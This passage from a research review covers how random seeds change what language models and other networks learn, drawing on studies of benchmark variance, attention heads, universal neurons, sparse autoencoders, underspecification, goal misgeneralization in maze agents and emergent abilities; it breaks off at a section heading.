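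How closely models trained with different seeds agreed depended on the kind of word. By the end of training, their predictions were close for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of", but for rare words they were further apart than before training. The seed also affected predictions of content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) more than predictions of function words. A regression that considered frequency and word type together supported both patterns.

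The last phase starts as the models get better at using distant context, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that the mechanism behind this ability also makes training more stable. However, the learning rate in these runs rises to a peak around step 2,000, which is when the models stop growing apart. The learning-rate schedule could explain the timing equally well, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that it may have distorted the early phases. Repeating the runs with a different schedule could test this. The two later phases also appear in MultiBERTs, which has no checkpoints early enough to show the others.

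### Ten runs with seven billion parameters

The largest PolyPythias models are very small by current standards. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with seven billion parameters each, using the design of Meta's Llama 2, on 210 billion tokens. They changed only the starting weights and kept the data in the same order.

The table compares the spread between seeds with the standard error due to the limited number of test questions. Both are in percentage points and averaged over 21 checkpoints, while the scores are from the end of training. The standard errors are the 95% confidence intervals that Madaan and colleagues report, divided by 1.96.

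| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
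| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The ten models scored almost the same on HellaSwag, so none of them can have failed the way the two PolyPythias runs did. This is evidence against the idea that larger models are simply less stable, but ten runs without such a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval, but they compare one standard deviation with about two standard errors. On the last three tests in the table, the standard deviation across seeds exceeds one standard error, which is more variation than the limited number of questions can explain. If the runs were equally good and their errors on different questions were independent, as Jordan found for image classifiers, the standard deviation could not exceed the standard error.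 On these three tests, a seed that does better on some questions therefore also tends to do better on others.

The variation in MMLU scores may have a trivial cause. The models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that can't do a test may favour one answer letter, which raises or lowers its score on thousands of questions. When Madaan and colleagues had the same ten models choose between the full texts of the answers instead of the letters, the average score rose to 37.5% and the standard deviation fell to 0.22.

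For comparing two data sets, the spread between seeds is more useful than the confidence interval. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test questions, but both models answer the same questions. On HellaSwag, the interval extends 0.93 points either way, so if two single runs differed by 0.9 points, each score would lie inside the other's interval. Yet 0.9 points is about three times the standard deviation of the difference between two seeds ($0.21 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 0.30).

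### Traces of the starting weights

An untrained model's weights are random, but it still predicts some tokens more often than others. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained models 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded each model's top prediction for the next token. If all tokens were equally likely to be the top prediction, each would be so about once in 50,000 sequences. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token was the top prediction for 6.35% of the longest sequences. With a different seed, another token was the top prediction for 10.2%. The effect was far weaker in a small Llama-type model, where the most frequently predicted token was the top prediction for only six to nine sequences in 10,000.

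Li and colleagues explain the preference by the way information passes through the network. Many networks use activation functions that let positive numbers through and suppress negative ones. The outputs are then positive on average whatever the input, so unrelated inputs come out pointing partly in the same direction. For the simplest such function, ReLU, two unrelated inputs come out with an expected cosine similarity of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. Attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens, takes almost a plain average of them in an untrained model. Averaging $T$ tokens leaves the shared part alone but divides the variance of everything else by $T$, which raises the similarity to

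$$\frac{1/\pi}{1/\pi + (1 - 1/\pi)/T} = \frac{T}{T + \pi - 1}$$

At 128 tokens this is 0.98. The network therefore turns almost any long input into nearly the same internal direction, which depends on the random weights. It then predicts the tokens whose vectors happen to lie in that direction.

Some of a model's initial biases persist after training. Li and colleagues trained a model from one seed on a large collection of web pages and compared its checkpoints with its untrained version. For each of the 50 most biased dimensions of the last hidden layer, they calculated the correlation between the checkpoint's and the untrained model's responses to random input. The correlations were small but on average higher than those with a model that had started from another seed, although the two sets of values overlapped.

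That experiment used only two seeds. In a related paper, *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned the effect into a test of whether a trained model descends from a given set of starting weights. They report that the test works at every stage of training, on Llama-type and Qwen-type models, and after changes to the data or the weights.

A trace that shows up on random tokens may not affect anything a user would notice, but seeds can also leave traces in ordinary text. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could tell which of several models had written a text even when the models had trained on exactly the same data, and in some cases when only the seed differed. These traces may be unrelated to the preferences of the untrained model, since two runs that start from different weights can also develop different tendencies during training.

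### Do repeat runs build the same parts?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by what its parts do. They often study one model, so their explanations may apply only to that model. The parts they study most are attention heads, which control how much information each position in the text receives from each earlier position. An induction head, for example, continues patterns. If a text has mentioned "Professor Okafor" and the word "Professor" appears again, the head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

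Induction heads probably form at about the same time in every seed, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Van der Wal and colleagues did not track them in each run. They cite earlier work in which induction heads and several other mechanisms appeared in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens, or roughly steps 1,000 to 5,000, regardless of model size. Fehlauer and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve when it gets 400 tokens of context instead of 50, which is a symptom of induction heads, and found that this improvement rose around step 2,000. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared seeds at four Pythia sizes for a simpler type of head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Larger models developed these heads earlier and more strongly.

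The same kind of attention head can also form in different layers in different runs. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how models work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for the head that attends most strongly from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. In all nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, this attention grew most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. Rivière and Trott describe these models as having seen the data in the same order. Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained them, say that both the starting weights and the data order varied, so either could have determined the layer.

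In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared whole models instead of single heads. They trained a model with three million parameters and 16 attention heads four times, each with a different seed. They made small random changes to the weights of each head and estimated whether the changes that harmed the model overall also harmed its prediction of a particular token. This gives 16 numbers, one per head, for every token in its context. They then plotted the tokens in two dimensions, using a standard method that places tokens close together if the heads treat them similarly.

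The resulting picture looks like a snake that thickens during training as the induction heads form. Wang and colleagues describe the snake's structure and growth as remarkably similar across the four seeds. They judged this by eye. Some similarity was to be expected, because one dimension accounts for 95% of the variation at the end of training, which would make almost any such picture long and thin. The same kinds of token, such as numbers, word endings and repeated phrases, also tended to occupy the same parts of the snake in each seed, which is better evidence of similarity.

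Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, quantified the comparison and used far more runs. They trained 26 designs based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using 50 seeds for most designs and five for the largest. For each head in one model, they found the head in the same layer of every other model with the most similar attention pattern on 100 prompts, then averaged these best scores. In an eight-layer model, the average was close to 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. In deeper designs, the middle layers were generally the least consistent.

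The high scores in the first layer may partly be an artefact of the method. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours within the same model, while those in the middle are more distinctive. A head with many near-copies is easy to match with a head in another model, so a score near 1.0 doesn't show that each head has its own counterpart. The scores also fell as prompts got longer, so they measure how alike the heads are on certain inputs, not in general.

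Two further results suggest that the differences matter less than they seem to. The residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to, was more similar across seeds than the heads that feed into it, so different heads can apparently add up to similar information. The amount of variation also depended on the training recipe. When Bali and colleagues switched to a version of the optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights, the heads in deeper models became much more consistent across seeds, while the models' ability to predict text hardly changed.

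### Neurons shared between seeds

Neurons, the individual units in a network's layers, overlap even less. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, recorded the activity of every neuron in five GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated most with it. Among tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate well by chance, so they set a baseline by repeating the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer together. They called a neuron universal if its correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average.

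Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized GPT-2 were shared across training runs. The proportion was about the same in a Pythia model and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. The shared neurons usually had clear functions. Some responded to words beginning with a certain letter, one to a comma in the previous token, and one to medical text.

The exact percentage means little because it depends on the chosen threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis at three points in the training of the small model. At the latest point, 5.7% of neurons were universal with a threshold of 0.5, 11.3% with 0.4, and 2.4% with 0.6. The share grew slightly during training, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next.

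Nandan and colleagues also found that switching off the universal neurons disturbed the model's predictions far more than switching off the others. They say they switched off all the other neurons, about 95% of the total, with very little effect. This would be remarkable if true, and it needs replication before anyone concludes that the model's predictions depend mostly on the universal neurons.

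Two models can store the same information even when their neurons overlap little. One model might use a single neuron for medical text, while another spreads the same signal over fifty neurons that also do other things. Their best-matching neurons would correlate poorly, but a probe could detect medical text in either model.

### When the measuring tool has a seed of its own

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the internal activity of a finished model. It learns to rebuild each pattern of activity from just a few features in a large dictionary. Many of these features match ideas that people recognise, such as legal citations or percentages. Researchers could compare two models by training an autoencoder on each and counting the features the two autoencoders share.

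However, the autoencoder also starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, repeatedly trained autoencoders on the same fixed model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's seed. They found the best overall pairing between the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its features were similar enough both in what activates them and in what they contribute to the output. Only 30% were shared for Meta's Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, and 42% for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, with about 33,000 features.

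Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so each autoencoder probably misses real features that another would learn. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Two autoencoders trained on one model shared 30% of their features. If someone trained an autoencoder on each of two repeat runs of Llama 3 8B and found the same figure, it would not show that the two models are mostly different inside. Training the autoencoder is a second random stage and, like fine-tuning, adds its own variation. The researcher first has to run the tool several times on each model to measure this variation, and can attribute to the models only the disagreement beyond it.

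Studies can also overestimate how similar features are. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that found matching features in neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They later learned that all the autoencoders in the collection it used had started from the same seed, which probably made the features look more alike than they were.

The problem is worse with some tools than with others. Paulo and Belrose found that an older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the current standard one, that longer training improved consistency and that larger dictionaries reduced it. Earlier studies with smaller dictionaries had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons, and Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns. Neither method trains a second network, so both avoid this source of error. Probes do need training, so the probe results for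 the PolyPythias include some variation from the tool, though evidently not enough to hide how similar the curves were.

### What "the same" means

Whether two runs produced "the same model" depends on what one compares. Two models with equal loss predict text equally well on average but may predict different words. Two models with equal average scores got the same number of questions right, but perhaps not the same questions. These averages may be enough for someone choosing between two training recipes. But a hospital that has checked a model's answers to particular questions needs those answers to stay the same, and at the model sizes in the PolyPythias, a new seed would change many of them.

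Comparing weights directly doesn't show whether two models have the same internal parts, because renumbering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weight files but not the model's behavior. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several more useful questions: whether two models give the same outputs, whether they compute them by the same steps, whether they hold the same information inside, and whether individual parts do the same job. The answers can differ for the same pair of models. For example, two seeds of Pythia-14M may both have a head that links "lamb" to "marinated" at the same point in training, but in different layers. A safety team that monitors a particular head would therefore have to find it again after every retraining.

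## Repeated training when the data fit more than one rule

Chance matters most when the training data fit two rules that disagree only on new cases, as with the recipe model's grams and cups. Either rule gives a low loss on the training examples. The model's design may make one rule easier to learn, but if it doesn't, which rule the model learns depends on the seed.

### Two rules for forming a question

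To turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb, such as "do" or "can", to the front. Someone who had heard only simple questions might think that the rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The real rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires knowing how the sentence is put together. The two rules usually produce the same question:

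| Statement | Moving the first auxiliary | Moving the main auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The newts do see my yak. | Do the newts see my yak? | Do the newts see my yak? |
| The newts do see my yak who doesn't fly. | Do the newts see my yak who doesn't fly? | Do the newts see my yak who doesn't fly? |
| The newts who don't fly do see my yak. | Don't the newts who fly do see my yak? | Do the newts who don't fly see my yak? |

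McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained small networks on this puzzle. The networks learned to form questions from statements like the first two. Statements like the third appeared only in a second task, repeating a statement unchanged, so no training example showed how to turn one into a question. After training, the researchers tested the networks on forming those questions. They checked only the first word ("don't" or "do"), because the networks often made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence.

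The puzzle comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions like the one in the third row but all learn the correct rule, so people must be born with a preference for rules based on sentence structure. Linguists still dispute this. Researchers can look for such a preference in networks directly by training the same design many times. McCoy and colleagues trained each of their designs 100 times.

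Some designs strongly favored one rule. The typical LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward, chose the main auxiliary in 5% of cases or fewer. In a simpler network with one kind of attention, the figure ranged from 17% to 90% depending on the seed. Ambiguous data therefore lead to different results only if the design doesn't strongly favor one rule.

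### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

The question puzzle uses an artificial language of 75 words. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found the same problem in ordinary English. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model can do well on the training data with the shortcut of answering "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second.

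They then tested the models on pairs where the shortcut fails. In the last three rows of the table, the first sentence in a pair never implies the second, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor") | 0% | 66% | 19% |
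| Added phrase ("The tourist by the manager saw the artists", "The artists saw the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor", "The student stopped the doctor") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The ordinary test did not reveal these differences. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of its questions, and all 100 models answered 6,526 of the 9,815 correctly. Accuracy on swapped sentences had a standard deviation of 17 points, which is too large to be explained by luck with particular test sentences. If errors on different sentences were independent, as Jordan found errors on ordinary photographs to be, the standard deviation would be at most 5 points even on a test with only 100 sentences.

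All 100 models failed on the passive sentences, which is just as informative. Something the runs had in common must have caused this, either the fine-tuning data or the pretrained BERT they all started from. Someone who tested only one model might have seen it fail on both swapped and passive sentences, and couldn't have known that another seed could improve the result on swapped sentences but probably not on passive ones.

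The 100 runs differed only in the order of the data and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models would vary even more if someone also repeated the pretraining. They think the loss has many equally good low points, and small random differences determine which one a run reaches.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the problem its usual name. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on an in-distribution test. If $R(f)$ is the average loss of a model $f$ on that test, these models form the set

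$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R(f) \le \min_g R(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. They may still behave very differently elsewhere.

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example that doesn't involve neural networks. In a standard model of epidemics, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate of $\beta$ per day and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ individually. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infected in the first case and less than 5% in the second. A program that fits the model to early data will settle on one such pair, depending on its starting values.

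Repeat runs can distinguish underspecification, which gives different runs different flaws, from a flaw that helps a model fit its training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention an example of the second kind, a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so any model that fits those data well should use them, and repeat runs should all have the same flaw. The 100 BERTs seem to have had a flaw of each kind.

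To find out how common the problem is, D'Amour and colleagues retrained a range of systems with new seeds. They trained one image classifier 50 times, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated copies. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. They also fine-tuned ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The versions varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test (p = 0.007). A hospital with that camera could therefore get a better or worse system depending on the seed, and the standard test wouldn't show which.

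### How the data determine whether a run settles

In the question puzzle, the training data can make a model more likely to learn one rule without including any question that distinguishes the rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the ambiguous questions and changed only the statements that the model had to copy. Some statements had a clause in the middle, as in "The newts who don't fly do see my yak". To predict the word after "fly", a model has to use the subject, "newts", so these statements favor tracking the structure of the sentence. Other statements had the clause at the end, and for these the nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one.

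Qin and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on each dataset with the same 50 seeds. When the data had no statements with a clause in the middle, all 50 models failed to learn the main-auxiliary rule. When all the copied statements had one, most models learned it. Every model scored 100% on the in-distribution test in both cases.

The results were least predictable when the data contained both kinds of statement. Some runs settled on one rule, while others kept switching back and forth during training. To measure the switching, Qin and colleagues tested each model on the new questions every 2,000 steps and averaged the change in accuracy from one test to the next:

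$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \left| \text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1} \right|$$

Runs with a low value always ended near 0% or 100%, which means they applied one rule throughout. When 10% of the statements favoured word order, some of these stable runs applied one rule and some applied the other. Runs with a high value could end anywhere in between. Their training loss and in-distribution accuracy stayed steady, so someone monitoring only those measures would not have noticed the switching.

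If one run ends at 20% and another at 70%, the two models may have learned different things, or both may have been switching between the rules and stopped at different points. A researcher can tell which by testing several late checkpoints from each run. The two clusters in Qin and colleagues' results are clear only when the unstable runs are left out.

The variety of the data also mattered. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct sentence structures among the copied statements, all of which now had a clause in the middle. With fewer than five structures, the models were stable but applied the correct rule only to structures they had seen in training. With 5 to 20, training was unstable and the result depended on the seed. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the general rule. Adding variety to a narrow data set can therefore make the outcome less predictable at first.

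### Counting brackets or checking that they nest

Some network designs reach the same rule with every seed, while others don't. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, trained networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. The networks could learn to accept any string with as many opening as closing brackets, or learn a stricter rule that also requires the brackets to nest, so that no bracket closes before it opens. Every training string either satisfied both rules, like "(())", or broke both, like "(()". The new test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of each bracket but didn't nest.

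Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, using five sets of starting weights and three data orders for each of 18 combinations of settings. A longer paper on the same models, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), reports the results in detail. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the new strings, 66 models accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, 28 rejected at least 90%, and the rest were in between. With the same settings, changing only the starting weights or only the data order could change the result by more than 90 percentage points.

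The LSTMs all leaned towards nesting, and each rejected more than 60% of the new strings. But the LSTMs that McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained to form questions strongly preferred word order, so LSTMs don't prefer structure in general. The LSTMs were also larger than any of the transformers, so the type of network may not be the only reason the two differed.

The transformers' design also limited how much the random seed could change the result. None of the 90 single-layer models learned the nesting rule. Of the 30 trained without weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the weights), 18 judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. These models didn't use that shortcut on the training strings, where it would often have failed. Li and colleagues think the models picked up the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

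A model's internal activity often showed which rule it had learned, even though its behaviour on familiar strings did not. Among the two- and three-layer models, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that marked where the nesting broke down in strings like those in training. Of the models that had such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head, so the absence of one was much weaker evidence of which rule a model had learned. A developer might use a check like this to predict how a model will treat cases nobody has thought to test, but the check doesn't explain how the model works. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns in models with the most common kind of such head, the models followed the nesting rule better.

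### Agents that pursue a colour or a shape

Training can also leave it unclear what an agent should pursue. In an earlier experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They mostly chose the gem, apparently because they had learned to pursue the colour and not the shape. That preference could have been a matter of luck, so *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze.

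After retraining with 100 seeds, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line, and some agents that reached their targets equally well made opposite choices. When the line was blue, all the agents preferred the gem.

The explanation has to do with the format of the images, which are three grids of numbers for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line from the red grid or the green grid alone, and nothing in training favours either one. An agent that relies on the green grid will see a green line but not a red one, and an agent that relies on the red grid will do the reverse. Neither will see a blue line well. "Colour" and "shape" were therefore the wrong descriptions of what most of these agents had learned, although they seemed to fit the first test.

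The mazes' backgrounds still affected how many agents relied on each grid, while the seed determined which agents did. The backgrounds had textures that weren't spread evenly over the three grids. With black backgrounds, the difference between the results for red and green lines disappeared.

Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still finding its way as well as the others. A single case is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 90.

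### Six versions of a speech model

A model of practical use can show the same pattern as these artificial mazes and brackets. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model built around a two-billion-parameter language model. They repeated the fine-tuning with six seeds, using 460 hours of clear recordings of people reading books aloud. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the share of words the models got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, it differed by 8.57 points. The seed with the fewest errors on the held-out book recordings had the most on Common Voice.

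Many ways of turning sound into text work equally well for clear recordings of books but evidently not equally well for other speech, although there is no pair of clearly defined rules here.

The seed also affected the model's fairness across groups of speakers. Black speakers had the highest error rate, and the six models' error rates on their recordings differed by 4.68 points. A 95% interval calculated from only one model, accounting only for the choice of test recordings, would have been 1.76 points wide. A comparison of fairness between two speech models could therefore reflect the seed more than anything the developers did.

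All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the data order and dropout. When Ginjala and colleagues switched off dropout in four of the runs, 78% of the standard deviation in their main fairness measure remained. Most of the variation probably came from the order of the recordings, although they didn't rule out rounding differences on the chips. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings greatly reduced the seed's effect but didn't eliminate it, while going through the original 460 hours three times didn't help.

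### When a gradual change looks like a sudden gain

Researchers often train one model at each of several sizes and plot the scores. On some tests, small models all fail, and then the score jumps at a certain size. A skill that appears this way is usually called an emergent ability. One well-known explanation for the jump is that the skill requires a model of a certain size. Another, described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that the way the test is scored creates the illusion of a jump.

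*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) offers a third explanation for why skills seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. At a given size, only some seeds produce a model that learns the skill, and the share that do grows gradually with size. Someone who trains only one model per size can see a failure at one size and a success at the next, and conclude that the skill appeared suddenly.

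Suppose a run that succeeds scores 90%, a run that fails scores 5%, and the probability of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, at any of the three steps. There is a 39% chance that the score will drop at least once, and an 8% chance that all four models will succeed or all four will fail.

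Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Here too, two rules fit the training data, one that works for any length and one that works only for familiar lengths. The researchers used 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of models that mostly failed on the longer numbers and another that mostly succeeded. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose much more smoothly.

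Part of the change really was sudden. Among models of a fixed width, some runs began to do very well once the models had three layers. Zhao and colleagues take three layers as the minimum size for the skill. Most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have put the minimum too high.

### Why a smoother score doesn't remove the clusters

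Some argue that such jumps are an illusion created by the scoring. Suppose a 40-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole answer right only 1.5% of the time. At 99% per digit this rises to 67%, and at 99.9% to 96%. A modest, steady improvement on single digits can therefore look like a sudden gain, while a score that gives credit for near misses would show the steady improvement.

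The same effect could create two clusters of seeds. If the models' accuracy per digit varied smoothly around 98%, say, all-or-nothing scoring would stretch small differences into large ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored the models with a continuous measure. For each addition problem $x$, they found the token to which the model gave the highest loss, and then averaged these losses over all the problems in the test set $X$:

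$$\text{error}(f, X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_i L\big(f(x_{0 \ldots i-1}), x_i\big)$$

This measure has no threshold, so a small improvement in the model's predictions always gives a small improvement in the score. The two clusters remained, so the successful and unsuccessful models differed in more than how close they came to a pass mark. The result was less clear on a second task, counting from one number to another, where the unsuccessful runs had a wide range of losses.

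Better overall training does not seem to explain why some runs succeeded. In a further experiment by Zhao and colleagues with 80 seeds, the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster. Yang and Park tested the point more directly with their models of city geometry, fine-tuning 266 pretraining runs, each from the checkpoint where its held-out loss was about 0.96. The fine-tuned models still differed widely on the mixed questions, despite starting from about the same loss.

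### Restarting the last layer of a larger model

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues repeated only part of the process. They took Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Repeating this with 80 seeds produced 80 models that had to relearn how to answer such questions, at a small fraction of the cost of 80 pretraining runs.

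Scores for the 0.5-billion-parameter version depended on the share of questions in the mixture. At 5%, most models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required form. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. The clusters at 10% also showed up in the loss, and a statistical test for more than one peak gave p < 0.001.

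Since guessing gives 25%, the clusters differ mainly in whether a model has learned to answer with one of the four letters, a much more basic skill than the subject knowledge the test is meant to measure. The runs also shared every layer except the replaced ones, so, as with repeated fine-tuning, the results can't show whether 80 full pretraining runs would have split the same way.

Some evidence comes from models trained from scratch. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines the PolyPythias and reports that individual skills appear abruptly and at random during training, when a model learns the attention patterns they depend on. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the average scores of these models rise at similar times in every seed, but an average over many skills can hide large variation in when each one appears.

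### Do larger models avoid the problem?

These differences between runs may be a weakness of small models, and much of the evidence points that way. In the addition experiment, larger models were more likely to reach the successful cluster. With 10% multiple-choice questions, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or better, while the smaller model's runs split into two clusters. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the larger model went through its data five times and the smaller one only twice. Zhao and colleagues' main text gives 80 seeds for the larger model, but an appendix gives 20. If none of 80 runs failed, the failure rate could still be up to 4%, and with 20 runs, up to 14%.

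Larger models also tend to train on more varied data, which may remove the ambiguity. Web text almost certainly contains many questions like the one in the third row of the newt table, so a model trained on trillions of words has direct evidence for the correct rule. But a developer who fine-tunes that model on a narrow set of examples may create new ambiguities, as happened with the speech model.

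Making a model larger doesn't always make the outcome more predictable, though. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on the question puzzle, with 90% of the copied statements favouring the correct rule, nearly all the three-layer models scored around 70% on the new questions. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The three-layer models couldn't learn either rule fully, so their scores could vary less. In the counting task, making the models wider reduced the share of successful runs at first, even as the successful ones improved.

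Larger models that researchers have retrained still vary from run to run. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger image classifier 30 times. Its standard deviation was lower than the smaller classifier's on pixelated photographs (0.8 points versus 2.4) but higher on photographs with altered contrast (1.9 versus 0.8). Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with an eight-billion-parameter speech model and three seeds. The range was 0.06 points on familiar recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice, where the smaller model's range was 8.57. But the smaller model was trained six times, and three runs usually cover a narrower range than six and are too few to show that the larger model is more consistent.

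Even if models learn each skill reliably once they are large enough, nobody knows in advance how large that is. A single run can fail because the model is too small or because the seed was unlucky. Telling which takes many runs at several sizes, and the size needed for addition is a poor guide to the size needed for another skill. A large model that is likely to learn each skill could also still miss some of them. If it had a 90% chance of learning each of 20 skills, independently of the others, one run would have only a 12% chance of learning all 20.

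## Removing parts of the language a model learns from

Networks trained from scratch to form questions usually learn to move the first auxiliary when their data fit both that rule and the correct one. Pretrained language models usually learn the correct rule from the same kind of data. Warstadt (2023) listed both findings in slides for a seminar talk and noted that comparing them is problematic because the pretraining text contains some direct evidence for the correct rule.

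A researcher can test whether a model needs that evidence by deleting it from the pretraining text and training again. Warstadt trained 48 versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, half on filtered text and half on unfiltered text. Each combination of filtering, type of text (written or spoken) and amount of text (one million to one billion words) had three runs. Warstadt discarded failed runs, which keeps them from distorting the averages but also hides some of the variation between runs.

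Researchers call this method controlled rearing, by analogy with raising animals without some ordinary experience. They also call it filtered-corpus training, a name that comes from Patil, Jumelet and colleagues. In 2024 that group concluded that language models can learn from indirect evidence, meaning text that bears on a construction (a grammatical pattern) without containing an example of it.

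If a model still has the skill after the removal, that kind of learner didn't need direct examples to acquire it. One successful run is enough to show this if the filter and the test both work, because the claim is only that such learning is possible. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model might have needed the missing examples, more text of any kind or a different seed. Even if three runs all fail, up to 63% of runs with the same recipe could still succeed.

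### A phrase that the models never saw

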